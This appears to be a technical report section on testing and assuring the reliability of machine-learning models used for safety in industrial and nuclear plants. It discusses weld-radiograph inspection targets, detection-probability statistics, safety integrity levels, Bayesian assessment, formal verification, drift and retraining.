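*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, gives a method for turning a plant's needs into requirements on a model. The three ministries, responsible for industry, fire protection and labour, first issued the guideline in November 2020, and the second edition of March 2021 appears to be the latest. The guideline is not binding: the notice that accompanied the revision, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), describes itself as advice.

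The method has three steps:

- **Quality in use** is what the people at the plant need from the whole system.
- **External quality** is what the model's output must be like to meet that need. It covers "risk avoidance", which concerns dangerous errors, and "performance", which concerns efficiency.
- **Internal quality** is what the data, the model and its upkeep must be like to produce such output.

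One of the guideline's examples is similar to the refinery above. A camera, which may be on a drone, photographs the outside of the pipes, and a model decides which places a maintenance engineer should inspect on site. The system must not overlook any pipe that requires an inspection, so the model's false-negative rate should be as low as possible. The system must also reduce the number of inspections, so the false-positive rate must stay within a set limit.

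The operator then uses a table to find how strict the requirement on dangerous errors must be, based on the harm an error could do and the chance that a person will catch it. In the pipe example, nobody visits a place that the model has cleared, no other device corrects the model, and no independent system prevents a leak, so the strictest column applies. If an error could cause even a scratch that the victim could not easily avoid, this column gives no level, and the operator has to carry out a full safety analysis or change the design. If the same model only gave supplementary information to an engineer who made the decision, the table would require only level 0.1, the lowest above zero, for an error that could cause a scratch. The guideline also bars trained models from safety functions that may fail no more than once in a hundred demands.

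The level determines how thoroughly the developers must prepare the data and test the model. According to the guideline, developers using pipe photographs should consider sunlight, weather, season, time of day, paint, snow and blurred images. If insulation covers a pipe, the model can only judge the insulation. The developers need enough photographs of every situation, but each situation should also appear about as often as it does at the plant. These aims conflict when a situation is rare. If snow lies on the pipes for three days a year, a proportional collection has hardly any pictures of snow.

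The council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes how companies applied the method. Mitsubishi Chemical and the electronics company NEC built a model that grades corrosion at the points where pipes rest on beams. Grade A requires action, B requires follow-up and C means no problem. The dangerous error is to grade an A or a B as a C, and the companies kept their normal patrols to catch it. Yokogawa Electric's model predicts the thickness of a pipe's wall, so there are no right and wrong grades to count. The company instead set separate limits for overestimates and underestimates. An overestimate can hide a coming leak, whereas an underestimate leads to unnecessary maintenance.

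The summary gives no figures for these limits, and its only requirement for missed corrosion is to minimise the error, which a test cannot check. The guideline allows developers to set the final numbers late, based on early trials and the data they have been able to collect. This is realistic, because nobody knows beforehand what a model can achieve, but it makes it easy to choose a target that fits the model instead of the plant. The guideline also allows the operator to derive the number for dangerous errors from the plant's other protection, as in the refinery calculation. An operator who does this first will notice if the model falls short of what the plant needs.

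The general guideline behind the method has been revised since 2021. The plant guideline uses the first edition, while the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) from AIST, Japan's national institute for industrial science, is the English version of the third. In Japan's nuclear industry, 河合, 小野寺 and colleagues, in *Views on Risk Avoidance of AI/ML*, have drafted a version that sets the risk level differently, because nuclear risks do not always match those of other industries.

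### The British weld radiographs

Under the weld proposal in ONR's sandbox, the system must detect 90 per cent of serious defects with 95 per cent confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. The system would look for pores, wormholes (elongated gas cavities) and lack of fusion, where the weld metal has not joined the metal beside it. The main hazard is a leak of radioactive material.

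The first AI component separates films with defects from films without, and the second sorts the defects into acceptable ones and those that need action. A serious defect reaches the radiographer only if both components get it right. If each does so 90 per cent of the time, the system finds only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of serious defects. To reach 90 per cent overall, each component must be right about 95 per cent of the time. The developers therefore have to test the complete system against the target, as well as each component.

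The "95 per cent confidence" means that a system which finds 90 per cent of defects or fewer has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. If the true detection rate is exactly 90 per cent, the chance of finding all *n* independent defects is 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.052 for 28 defects, which is slightly too high, and 0.047 for 29. The test therefore needs at least 29 defects if no misses are allowed.

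If the test allows one miss, the chance of passing also includes all the ways of missing exactly one defect:

0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

This first falls below 0.05 at 46 defects. With two misses allowed, the test needs 61 defects.

| Misses allowed | Defects needed | Chance of passing if the system finds 90% | Chance of passing if it finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 32% |
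| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 41% |

The smallest test, with 29 defects, is a poor choice for developers. A system that finds 95 per cent of defects is better than the standard requires, yet it fails this test about three times in four, as the right-hand column shows. A good system is more likely to pass a larger test, but a larger test needs more defects.

The developers must choose the size of the test before it starts. If they plan for 29 defects but add 17 more, to reach 46, when the system misses one, a system that finds only 90 per cent of defects gets a second chance to pass. Its overall probability of passing rises from 4.7 to 7.2 per cent. The defects must also be independent. Twenty-nine pictures of the same pore count as one defect, because a model that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest.

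A system that passes may still miss one serious defect in ten. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* notes that one such inspection of an aircraft reduces the probability of a catastrophic failure by only about a factor of ten. In the weld proposal, the radiographer also re-reads a sample of the cleared films, but this is unlikely to catch any particular missed defect. In the example of 10,000 films, the sample is 5 per cent of the 9,415 cleared films, or about 471, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it contains none of the ten missed defects. The sample is more useful for noticing that the model has become much worse. If the model missed 50 defects instead of ten, there would be a more than 90 per cent chance that the sample contained at least one of them.

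### Why the size of a defect matters

A pore shows up on a radiograph because the radiation passes through less metal there. About 13 millimetres of steel halves the radiation from the iridium source that inspectors often use for welds. A pore 1 millimetre deep therefore lets through about 5 per cent more radiation than the metal around it, and a pore 0.2 millimetres deep only about 1 per cent more. The grain of the film can easily hide such a faint difference. Lack of fusion leaves a thin, flat gap that hardly shows unless the beam runs along it.

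Engineers describe an inspection with a curve that gives the probability of detection for each defect size. AFGROW, a reference site on cracks in aircraft structures, notes that no practical size is certain to be detected. Inspectors instead quote the size at which they are 95 per cent confident of finding at least 90 per cent of defects.

A single recall figure does not show this curve, and it changes with the mix of defect sizes in the test set. Suppose a model finds 99 per cent of 4-millimetre pores and 50 per cent of 1-millimetre pores. Its recall is 94 per cent on a test set with nine large pores for every small one, but about 75 per cent on a set with equal numbers. Developers could pass the 29-defect test by choosing large defects. According to AFGROW, adding many very large cracks does not make the estimated curve more precise, because almost any method finds them.

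ONR's summary states the weld target for serious defects as a group, without a size. To make the target testable, the developers would have to name the smallest defect of each type that the system must find, then test the system on defects of that size. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), a NASA guide, gives the 29-specimen test for this purpose, with every flaw at one target size. Estimating the size that an inspection can reliably detect takes at least 40 to 60 flaws of varying sizes. Testing the three types of weld defect at their target sizes would take 87 defects, 29 of each type, if the system misses none.

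In a conventional inspection, engineers can often test a few worst-case defects and use physics to argue that the rest are easier to find. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), from the European network for nuclear inspection, warns that these worst cases may need to change for a trained model. A person can easily spot a large pore, but a model might miss it if every pore in its training films was small. Developers therefore need to test the model on large defects too.

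### Testing without sound welds

ONR reports that the developers trained and tested the weld models on images of each type of defect, with no "normal" images in either set. Such a test can measure how many defects the models find and how well they tell one type from another, but not how often they flag a sound weld. Without that rate, nobody can calculate the precision or how many films the radiographer would have to read.

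The gap also weakens the detection result. As Koshti and colleagues observe, an inspector who calls everything a flaw has a detection rate of 100 per cent. A model that always answered "defect" would pass the 29-defect test, and a test set with only defective films would not reveal this fault. The weld models may be much better than that, because most of a defective film shows sound metal, and a model that has to mark the position of the defect learns something about sound metal too. But a sound film can have scratches, processing marks or an uneven weld surface that resemble a defect, and the developers need to know how the model reacts to them.

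This is the easiest weakness to fix, because sound welds are plentiful. Koshti and colleagues suggest a false-call rate of 1 per cent, again with 95 per cent confidence. Testing 299 sound films without a false alarm would show this, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. For a limit of 5 per cent, 59 would be enough.

ENIQ asks for representative flaws and representative non-flaws in the data, and gives another reason to count false alarms. Because an inspection has far more opportunities for a false alarm than for a missed defect, a rise in false alarms will probably be the first sign that the films have changed in a way the training data did not cover. The operator can notice that rise only if someone measured the false-alarm rate at the start.

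ENIQ also adjusts the tests to the model's role. Where people examine only the areas that the model flags, as in the weld proposal, the tests must concentrate on detection, because nobody checks the other areas. Even a model that only gives a second opinion needs testing, since it may influence people. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) lists this 2021 advice among its recommended practices, so it is still in use.

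### Too few defects to learn from

Good manufacturing produces few defects, so developers have few to use for training and testing. The 10,000 films in the example contain 100 defects, and the smallest test for three types of defect uses 87 of them. That would leave only 13 for training, even if those 87 all happened to be the right size. Making defects on purpose is expensive. An early NASA study of crack detection, reported by Bishop in 1973, used more than 400 flaws, and NASA says that producing 400 cracked specimens today would be "cost prohibitive".

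Koshti and colleagues offer a method for tests with fewer than 29 flaws. It uses the strength of each signal instead of just counting hits and misses, so each specimen yields more information. The method requires a signal that depends on the size of the flaw, as the echo does in many ultrasonic inspections. An AI model's score may not depend on size in this way, since it can be higher for a small, typical pore than for a large, odd one. Developers would have to check how the score varies with flaw size before using the method for AI.

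Developers can create more training examples from the few they have. The simplest way is to rotate real images or change their brightness. A more elaborate way is to cut a pore out of one radiograph, alter its size and contrast, and insert it into a radiograph of a sound weld. Developers can also use physics to calculate how a defect of a chosen shape would look. *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* reports that such methods have produced enough training data from limited sets of flaws, and that the resulting systems can outperform people at some detection tasks.

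Synthetic images can also teach a model the wrong features. If inserted pores have slightly sharper edges than real ones, the model may learn to look for those edges. It would then score very well on other synthetic films but miss real pores. Developers can check for this by inserting patches of sound metal in the same way and seeing whether the model flags them. They also have to keep all copies of an original defect in either the training data or the test data, or the test will include defects the model has effectively been trained on.

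ENIQ accepts simulated and altered data as long as developers declare them and justify them with physical reasoning or further studies. Such data are easier to justify in training than in the final test, because a test on real defects can reveal whether unrealistic training images have harmed the AI's performance. If the test images are also unrealistic, nothing will reveal that harm. The few real defects are therefore most valuable in the final test, even though developers would also like to train on them.

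Anomaly detection partly avoids the shortage. Under the Japanese guideline, developers of these models should cover normal operation thoroughly but don't have to cover every kind of abnormal data. The weld models, by contrast, had only defects to learn from. Developers still need some real faults to find out how many an anomaly detector misses.

### Figures from the waste projects

The two British waste projects show how much a performance figure depends on the rest of the system. For the waste-sorting system, which pairs a camera with a gamma detector, ONR put the model's detection performance at about 80 per cent in April 2026. The existing manual process has not sent any waste to the wrong place, and the operator wants to keep that record while sorting faster.

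If the 80 per cent figure is recall, the model misses one item in five. The gamma detector catches false positives but not these misses, because it checks only what the model has identified. To keep its present record, the operator would need either a much better model or a check on the items the model does not identify, such as a gamma measurement of the remaining waste.

For the sludge project, the preliminary target is to judge the runniness of at least two drops correctly in every set of three. Suppose the model judges a single drop correctly 80 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets at least two out of three right with a probability of 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or about 90 per cent. The errors may well not be independent, because the sludge, camera and light are the same for all three drops. If the light causes an error on one drop, it may cause errors on all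 three, in which case the gain from using three drops disappears. The developers expect to train the model with a test rig that drops materials of known runniness, and could use the rig to measure how often errors occur together.

### What a confidence score means

Many models give a number between 0 and 1 with each answer, such as "pore, 0.95". People easily mistake this for a 95 per cent chance that the answer is right. The number is also unrelated to the weld target's 95 per cent confidence, which describes a test on many defects, not the answer for one film.

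The number usually comes from a formula that turns the model's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two possible answers whose raw scores are *a* and *b*, the confidence in the first is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Further training can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. For example, raw scores of 4 and 1 give a confidence of 0.95. If training doubles them to 8 and 2, the answer stays the same but the confidence rises to 0.998. Training tends to push the scores apart this way because the algorithm keeps rewarding higher confidence on examples the model already gets right.

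Because the model's confidence scores must add up to 1, they cannot show that none of the available answers fits. If the only options are "pore", "wormhole" and "lack of fusion", the model has to divide its confidence among the three even when the weld is sound, and it may well give one of them a high score.

Developers can check whether the model's confidence scores match how often its answers are right. For example, about 90 per cent of the answers should be right for test films with a score of about 0.9. The model is calibrated if the other scores match in the same way, and developers can correct the scores if they do not. But the result holds only for films like those in the test.

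The share of films with defects matters especially for calibration. Suppose half the test films have a defect, and the model is calibrated on them. Among films with a score of 0.9, nine have a defect for every one that is sound. At the plant, only one film in 100 has a defect, so there are 99 sound films for every one with a defect. The odds that a film with a score of 0.9 has a defect then fall from 9:1 to 9:99, or one film in 12. A radiographer who relied on the score would expect a defect in nine films out of ten.

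To correct for this, the operator has to know how common defects are at the plant. The operator can estimate this from old inspection records. For example, ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware* describes how NASA used records of 33,630 bolt-hole inspections to judge how likely flaws are. Such records omit the defects that inspectors missed, so the estimate may be too low.

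An uncorrected score can still be useful for ranking films. If defective films tend to score higher than sound ones, the radiographer can read the highest-scoring films first, and the developers can choose a threshold by counting the missed defects and false alarms it produces on real films. They have to count these errors because a threshold of 0.9 does not mean that the system finds 90 per cent of the defects.

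## What test results prove, and for how long

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of an AI system's safety. Read literally, the first claim is too strong. If a weld model finds 29 out of 29 independent defects, its developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten, which is a failure probability, though an undemanding one. The claim is more convincing for the much lower probabilities that many safety functions need.

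A fixed model normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so the randomness in its errors comes from which input arrives next. Adelard notes that the errors are in principle systematic, but that engineers cannot work out which inputs cause them. It is therefore more practical to treat the errors as random.

### The argument, premise by premise

The regulators' paper and Adelard's report together supply an argument with four premises:

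1. Safety functions may fail only very rarely.
2. Tests can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs.
3. Nobody can predict how a trained model behaves between the tested inputs.
4. Nobody can inspect the model's reasoning to make up for the missing tests.

For a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits, so a billion tests would cover practically none of them.

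Conventional software also often has too many inputs to test them all, but engineers can choose a few tests that represent the rest. If a program closes a valve above 90 °C, they test readings just below, at and just above that boundary. They can skip most of the readings between 20 and 89 because the code contains a single comparison, so the program's behaviour can't change in that range. Adelard explains that this method may fail for AI because engineers may be unable to identify the boundaries, and people have observed errors in AI algorithms far from any boundary.

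Random testing avoids these difficulties, which arise when testers pick some inputs to represent others. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a country of 50 million as in a city of one million. Similarly, tests drawn at random from the inputs the plant will present measure the overall share of errors, however many inputs are possible and however erratic the model is between them, but they do not show where the errors are.

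The lack of inspection weakens the case for AI more. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software acknowledges that nobody can precisely measure the reliability of even conventional software. The task force includes nuclear regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, among them CNSC and ONR, and its paper sets out their common, non-binding technical positions. The members do not consider tests sufficient, so they want evidence about the finished product, the development process and the competence of the staff.

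The task force says its positions also apply to AI. One of them requires that others be able to trace the code to the software requirements, which is not possible with a trained model. Tests therefore have to support nearly all of a claim about an AI component, but only part of a claim about conventional software.

### How many tests a claim needs

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a band of permitted failure probability for a safety function. The international standard IEC 61508 defines the bands and also sets rules for development. The table gives the bands for rarely used functions, such as an automatic shutdown.

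| Level | Permitted probability of failure per demand | Failure-free tests needed to show the upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The calculation is the same as for the weld test. A system that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when *n* is about 3/*p*. Developers therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and about 30,000 for once in 10,000. At 99 per cent confidence, the number for once in 10,000 rises to about 46,000, close to the task force's rough figure of 50,000.

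A SIL covers the whole safety function, including the sensor and the valve, so the AI can account for only part of the allowed failure probability. If a function may fail once in 100 demands and the designers assign a tenth of that to the AI, the AI needs 2,995 tests instead of 299.

Engineers have run tests on this scale for conventional software. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, they tested the computer-based protection system with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. A run of 5,000 tests without a failure gives more than 99 per cent confidence in that figure.

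A computer can often check the results of such tests, because the correct output follows from the specification, but Adelard notes that most AI applications need a person to label each test or review the answer. At two minutes per radiograph, an expert would need about 100 hours for 2,995 radiographs and 1,000 hours for 29,956. The smaller workload is feasible, but all 2,995 radiographs have to be ones on which the model could make the error in question, and real defects are scarce.

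Testing cannot practically show that any software has a very low probability of failure. The task force wants regulators to treat claims below one failure in 10,000 with "extreme caution". For functions that work continuously, SIL 4 in IEC 61508 permits fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 million hours without failure, or 34,000 years. With 1,000 copies running side by side, it would still take 34 years.

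Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that quantifying the reliability of life-critical software at such levels was infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and saw subtle design faults as the main problem. A spare pump can take over when the first one wears out, but a second copy of a program contains the same design faults as the original. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4, while another notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

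Combining several weak systems does not solve the problem either. Four models that each fail once in ten demands would all fail on the same demand only once in 10,000 demands if their failures were independent. The task force does not allow such a claim, because different programs can fail together. Four models trained on the same radiographs could easily miss the same unusual defect.

These limits matter less at SIL 1 and SIL 2, where a few hundred or a few thousand tests may be possible, so the arithmetic alone does not rule out AI. The Japanese guideline for refineries and chemical plants is stricter and bars trained models from SIL 2 and above. It is harder to establish that the tests meet the conditions that make the arithmetic valid.

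### What the numbers assume

The tests have to be independent, as in the weld test. If 3,000 video frames show each stretch of pipe ten times, they provide only about 300 independent tests and support a claim of one failure in 100 instead of one in 1,000. Small departures from independence can also matter, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025).

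The tests must also have the same mix of inputs as the real demands. A shutdown system's real demands are accidents, which are rare, so years of normal readings would be the wrong sample. The NRC describes a study of a conventional digital system in which American and Korean laboratories used a test reactor's risk assessment to define the conditions that would call for a safety function. Engineers may need a plant simulator to generate realistic temperatures and pressures for such tests, and the task force points out that they then have to validate the simulator too.

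To measure a failure rate accurately, a test must detect every failure. Suppose the experts who label radiographs are wrong once in 1,000 films. A test with 30,000 films then contains about 30 wrong labels. A correct answer on those films counts as a failure, and a model that has learned the experts' mistakes scores better than it should. Without better labels, the test cannot support a claim of one error in 10,000. Several experts could label each film, but this adds to the cost and does not remove mistakes that they all make.

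Finally, test results apply only if the model in use is the one that was tested. With conventional software, engineers can often show that a small change leaves most of the program unaffected. Retraining can change a model's answer to any input, so earlier test results no longer apply.

### Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods combine test results with other evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, which states how likely each possible failure probability was before the tests, and updates it with the results. A flat prior treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. After *k* tests without failure, it gives a chance of

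(*k* + 1) / (*k* + *m* + 1)

that the next *m* demands will all succeed. After 1,000 successful tests, the chance that the next 1,000 demands succeed is therefore only about 50 per cent.

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only a few statements about the software and calculates the worst result that any matching prior could give. Suppose the assessor's only statement is that the software has a 90 per cent chance of being free from faults. If it does have faults, let *v* be its chance of getting through 1,000 demands. Once it has passed 1,000 tests, the chance that it also handles the next 1,000 demands is

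(0.9 + 0.1*v*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*v*)

This is at least 97 per cent for every value of *v*. A justified belief that the software may be perfect raises the result from 50 to 97 per cent without any extra tests.

The belief is also the weak point of this argument. An engineer might justify it for a short program after checking every line, but Adelard expects that an AI component will not respond accurately to all inputs. A single failed test would also end the argument, because it would prove that the software has faults, and the assessor's statement sets no limit on how bad faulty software can be. The guaranteed chance of success would then drop to zero, however many other tests had succeeded.

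Assessors need more tests when they assume less about the failure rate beforehand. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many tests would show a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 demands succeed. With the flat prior, assessors need 4,602 tests without failure. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000. Using the conservative method with only those probabilities, assessors need 46,861 tests without failure. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 with the flat prior and 52,320 with the conservative method.

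Researchers have used the method beyond conventional software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions earlier work on a program that sorts inputs into two classes, as a weld model does. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) removes the need to assume that tests are independent and cites uses on autonomous vehicles. The mathematics can therefore apply to AI. However, assessors of AI lack the other evidence about how the developers built the software, which allows assessors of conventional programs to start from a favourable belief.

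### Models of the operating conditions

Operating conditions are the range and mix of inputs for which an AI system is designed and tested. A reliability model based on them divides the inputs into groups, estimates the error rate in each, and weights it by how often the group occurs. Suppose 99 per cent of a plant's weld films show ordinary welds and 1 per cent show repaired ones, which look different. If the AI makes no errors on 2,995 ordinary films and 59 films of repairs, the developers can claim error rates below 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent, each with 95 per cent confidence. The overall limit is

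0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%

A random sample of 2,995 films would contain only about 30 repaired welds. Even if the test found no errors on those 30, it would show only that the error rate on repairs is below about 10 per cent. Testing repaired welds as a separate group reveals much more about them for little extra work.

To use the method, developers need to know which conditions matter and how often each occurs. Film type, steel thickness, exposure and many other conditions can affect a radiograph. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, and testing each combination 59 times would take about 3.5 million tests. Developers therefore have to assume that the model behaves similarly in similar combinations, which is close to the assumption that Adelard doubts. The method is most useful where a few known conditions account for most of the errors.

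### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a chosen range. Consider a tiny neural network that sets a cooling valve from a temperature *t* and a pressure *p*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two units and one output:

*a* = max(0, 2*t* − *p*)

*b* = max(0, *p* − *t*)

valve opening = (*a* + *b*) / 2

The engineers want to prove that the valve is at least 30 per cent open whenever the temperature is 0.8 or higher. In that range, *a* is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and *b* is never negative. The opening is therefore at least 0.3 for all of the infinitely many possible combinations of temperature and pressure.

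If the requirement were 40 per cent, this rough calculation could not prove that the network meets it, although it does. A verification program would then have to examine cases separately. When *p* is larger than *t*, both units are active and their sum is exactly *t*. When *p* is smaller, *b* is zero and *a* is larger than *t*. In both cases the sum is at least 0.8, so the valve is at least 40 per cent open. Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰. Good programs can exclude most of them, but the work still grows steeply with the size of the network.

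In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of this kind for experimental networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 units. Later programs can prove properties of much larger image networks, though mostly for small changes to a given image. For example, they can prove that no slight change in brightness will alter the model's answer for one radiograph.

A proof that a weld-inspection model gives the same answer at every brightness does not show that the answer is right, because the model may miss the same pore each time. To prove that the model finds all pores, engineers would need a formula that defines a pore in terms of pixels, and they have none. Formal verification is therefore better suited to a controller with a few sensor readings and a clear limit than to weld inspection. Even for a controller, it covers only the neural network, so a wrong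 sensor reading can still lead to a wrong valve setting.

### Capable models and demonstrated reliability

A more capable model needs just as many tests to support the same claim, but it is more likely to pass them. A model that really fails once in 10,000 demands has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 tests needed to support a claim of one failure in 1,000, while one that fails once in 100,000 has a 97 per cent chance. If the developers have only 299 suitable films, the tests cannot support a claim better than one failure in 100 for either model.

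A simple device, such as a temperature trip, may therefore be worth more in a safety case than a model that performs better. Similarly, Adelard notes that a decision tree, a machine learning model that sorts cases by a series of questions, can be easier to understand than other models but may be less effective.

The more capable model can still make the plant safer, for instance as an extra check on films a radiographer already reads. The safety case can include it as long as the evidence supports the claimed risk reduction.

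### Drift

Drift is a change in the plant, its sensors or its data that makes earlier training and test data unrepresentative. It can make a model less reliable even when the model itself stays the same. Suppose the weld model's true error rate is 0.1 per cent on ordinary films and 5 per cent on films of repaired welds. A new repair programme then raises the share of repaired welds from 1 to 10 per cent.

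| Share of repaired welds | Calculation | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% | 0.59% |

The model now makes about four times as many errors, although it is no worse on either kind of film. If the safety case allows an error rate of 0.2 per cent, the limit is reached when repaired welds make up about 2 per cent of the films. An operator who knows only the average of 0.15 per cent has no warning of this, but one who has tested the groups separately can calculate the threshold in advance and monitor the share of repairs.

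An accident is a sudden change of the same kind. If an upset makes every reading unusual, the relevant error rate is the 5 per cent for rare inputs, not the 0.15 per cent average. Adelard points out that plants have little real data from faults and sensor failures, when the AI's safety function often matters most. An average from normal operation can therefore greatly overstate how well an AI system would work in an emergency.

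CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift from model drift. Data drift means that the training data no longer represent the data in operation, as in the repair programme. Model drift means that the model no longer represents the process behind the data, for example after a plant switches to a new make of pump bearing that fails with less vibration. The readings may look familiar, but the same vibration level now indicates a bearing closer to failure. A monitor that watches the inputs can detect the extra repaired welds, but it may not notice the change in the bearings. To detect that change, the operator would have to compare the model's predictions with what fitters find when they open the pumps.

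Ageing sensors cause slower drift. Suppose a vibration sensor loses 2 per cent of its sensitivity each year. After ten years it shows only 82 per cent of the true value, so an alarm set at 4 millimetres per second does not sound until the true value reaches 4.9. Engineers can calculate this error and correct the alarm. A trained model, however, may combine the vibration with temperature and speed in a way that nobody can follow. In that case, only a test can show how the weak sensor affects the model's advice.

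Replacing the sensor can also cause a model trained on the old sensor's data to mistake a healthy pump for a failing one, because the new sensor reads about 22 per cent higher for the same vibration. Maintenance staff need to know this, because fitting a new sensor of the same type would normally count as a routine repair.

Developers can make a model less sensitive to drift through their choice of training data. According to Adelard, data that closely match the present plant may give better accuracy now, but more varied data may keep the model useful for longer. Similarly, ONR reports that participants in its 2023 pilot thought several streams of data could make the output less sensitive to small changes in any one of them.

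Moving a model to a new place can suddenly change its inputs. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building. An operator might want to use it in a room with safety equipment, where conditions may differ. The old test results would help the operator decide whether to try the move, but they would not show how well the system works in the new room.

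### Retraining and supplier updates

Retraining can correct the effects of drift, but it produces a different model. If developers add 50 films of repaired welds to the training data, the training algorithm adjusts values that the model also uses for ordinary welds, so the model may make new errors on films of those welds. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result, and therefore expects that any change to the data, the algorithm or the training process will probably require complete revalidation, which means showing again that the system meets its requirements.

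Testing many versions also weakens the evidence. If ten versions each fail once in 1,000 demands and developers test each on 2,995 fresh inputs, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes by luck. Reusing the same test data is no better, because the data then serve as validation data and overstate performance. The safety case should therefore record every version the developers tested, including those that failed.

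A supplier may change a model for reasons unrelated to the plant, such as lower running costs. ONR wants contracts to support secure and traceable updates wherever a change could invalidate earlier claims. The everyday purpose is to let the operator know that the model has changed, though this also protects against malicious updates. The supplier may not want to reveal its training data or test results, so before signing the contract, the operator should agree with the supplier on what evidence it will receive.

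Suppliers may also point to years of successful use at other sites. The task force accepts this as supporting evidence if the inputs and conditions there were equivalent, the supplier kept track of versions, and there was a way to report problems. The last condition is hard to meet for AI, because misses may go unreported for years if nobody re-reads the films that the model cleared.

### Deciding how much to test again

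Operators might put off useful repairs and updates if every change required a full test. Participants in the ONR sandbox concluded that not every change requires complete revalidation. ONR calls for a proportionate impact assessment to determine whether a change affects the system's inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it.

This conflicts less with Adelard's view than it may seem to, because Adelard is mainly concerned with changes to the model and its operating conditions. An assessment of the weld system might lead to the following decisions.

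| Change | Effect | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for the printed report | Model and inputs stay the same | Check that the report shows the right results |
| New film scanner | Model stays the same, but the images may differ | Scan the same films on both machines, then repeat the tests if the images or answers differ |
| Extra training films | Model changes | Run the full test, with fresh films |
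| Supplier update without details | Unknown | Treat it as a new model |

The task force has a similar rule for conventional software. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the machine, and a new version of the compiler normally requires new tests unless developers show that the instructions have not changed. An operator could apply this rule to AI by confirming that the model file and the program that runs it are identical to the tested versions.

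When a model has changed, comparing the old and new versions can reduce the testing needed. If both versions examine 30,000 unlabelled films and disagree on 60 of them (0.2 per cent), their error rates on those films can differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, because they are both right or both wrong on all the others. Experts need to read only the 60 films to find out which version does better. This comparison measures only the change in performance, so the operator still needs sound test results for the old version. It also reveals little about conditions that are rare or absent in the sample.

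A formal proof often takes less work to repeat than a test. It applies only to the exact network that was verified, so retraining invalidates it. But the requirement stays the same, and a computer can try to prove it for the retrained network without new labels.

### Models that keep learning

Suppose a continuously learning model updates itself every night, and experts confirm the right answer for 20 films a day. Collecting the 2,995 results needed to show no more than one error in 1,000 would take 150 days. By then the model would have changed 150 times, and most of the results would belong to earlier versions. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also warn that an earlier confirmation of performance can quickly become obsolete.

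The model may also be trained on its own mistakes as if they were correct answers. In the proposed weld system, a radiographer would see only a sample of the films the AI had cleared. If the system treated the rest as sound, every missed defect among them would become a training example of a sound weld. The next version would be more likely to miss similar defects, and the records would still show no problem.

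Nobody can test the future versions of a continuously learning model, because the data that will shape them do not exist yet. Adelard would therefore limit continuous learning to uses where the plant can tolerate any future behaviour of the AI. A model that suggests the order in which staff read routine reports might qualify, provided they read every report on time.

For other uses, the operator can collect new data continuously but keep the working model fixed. Developers then retrain a separate copy, perhaps once a year, and test it before it replaces the working model. The working model may be out of date for months after a change in the plant, but the operator always knows which version is running and which test results apply to it.

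## Keeping the plant safe when the AI is wrong

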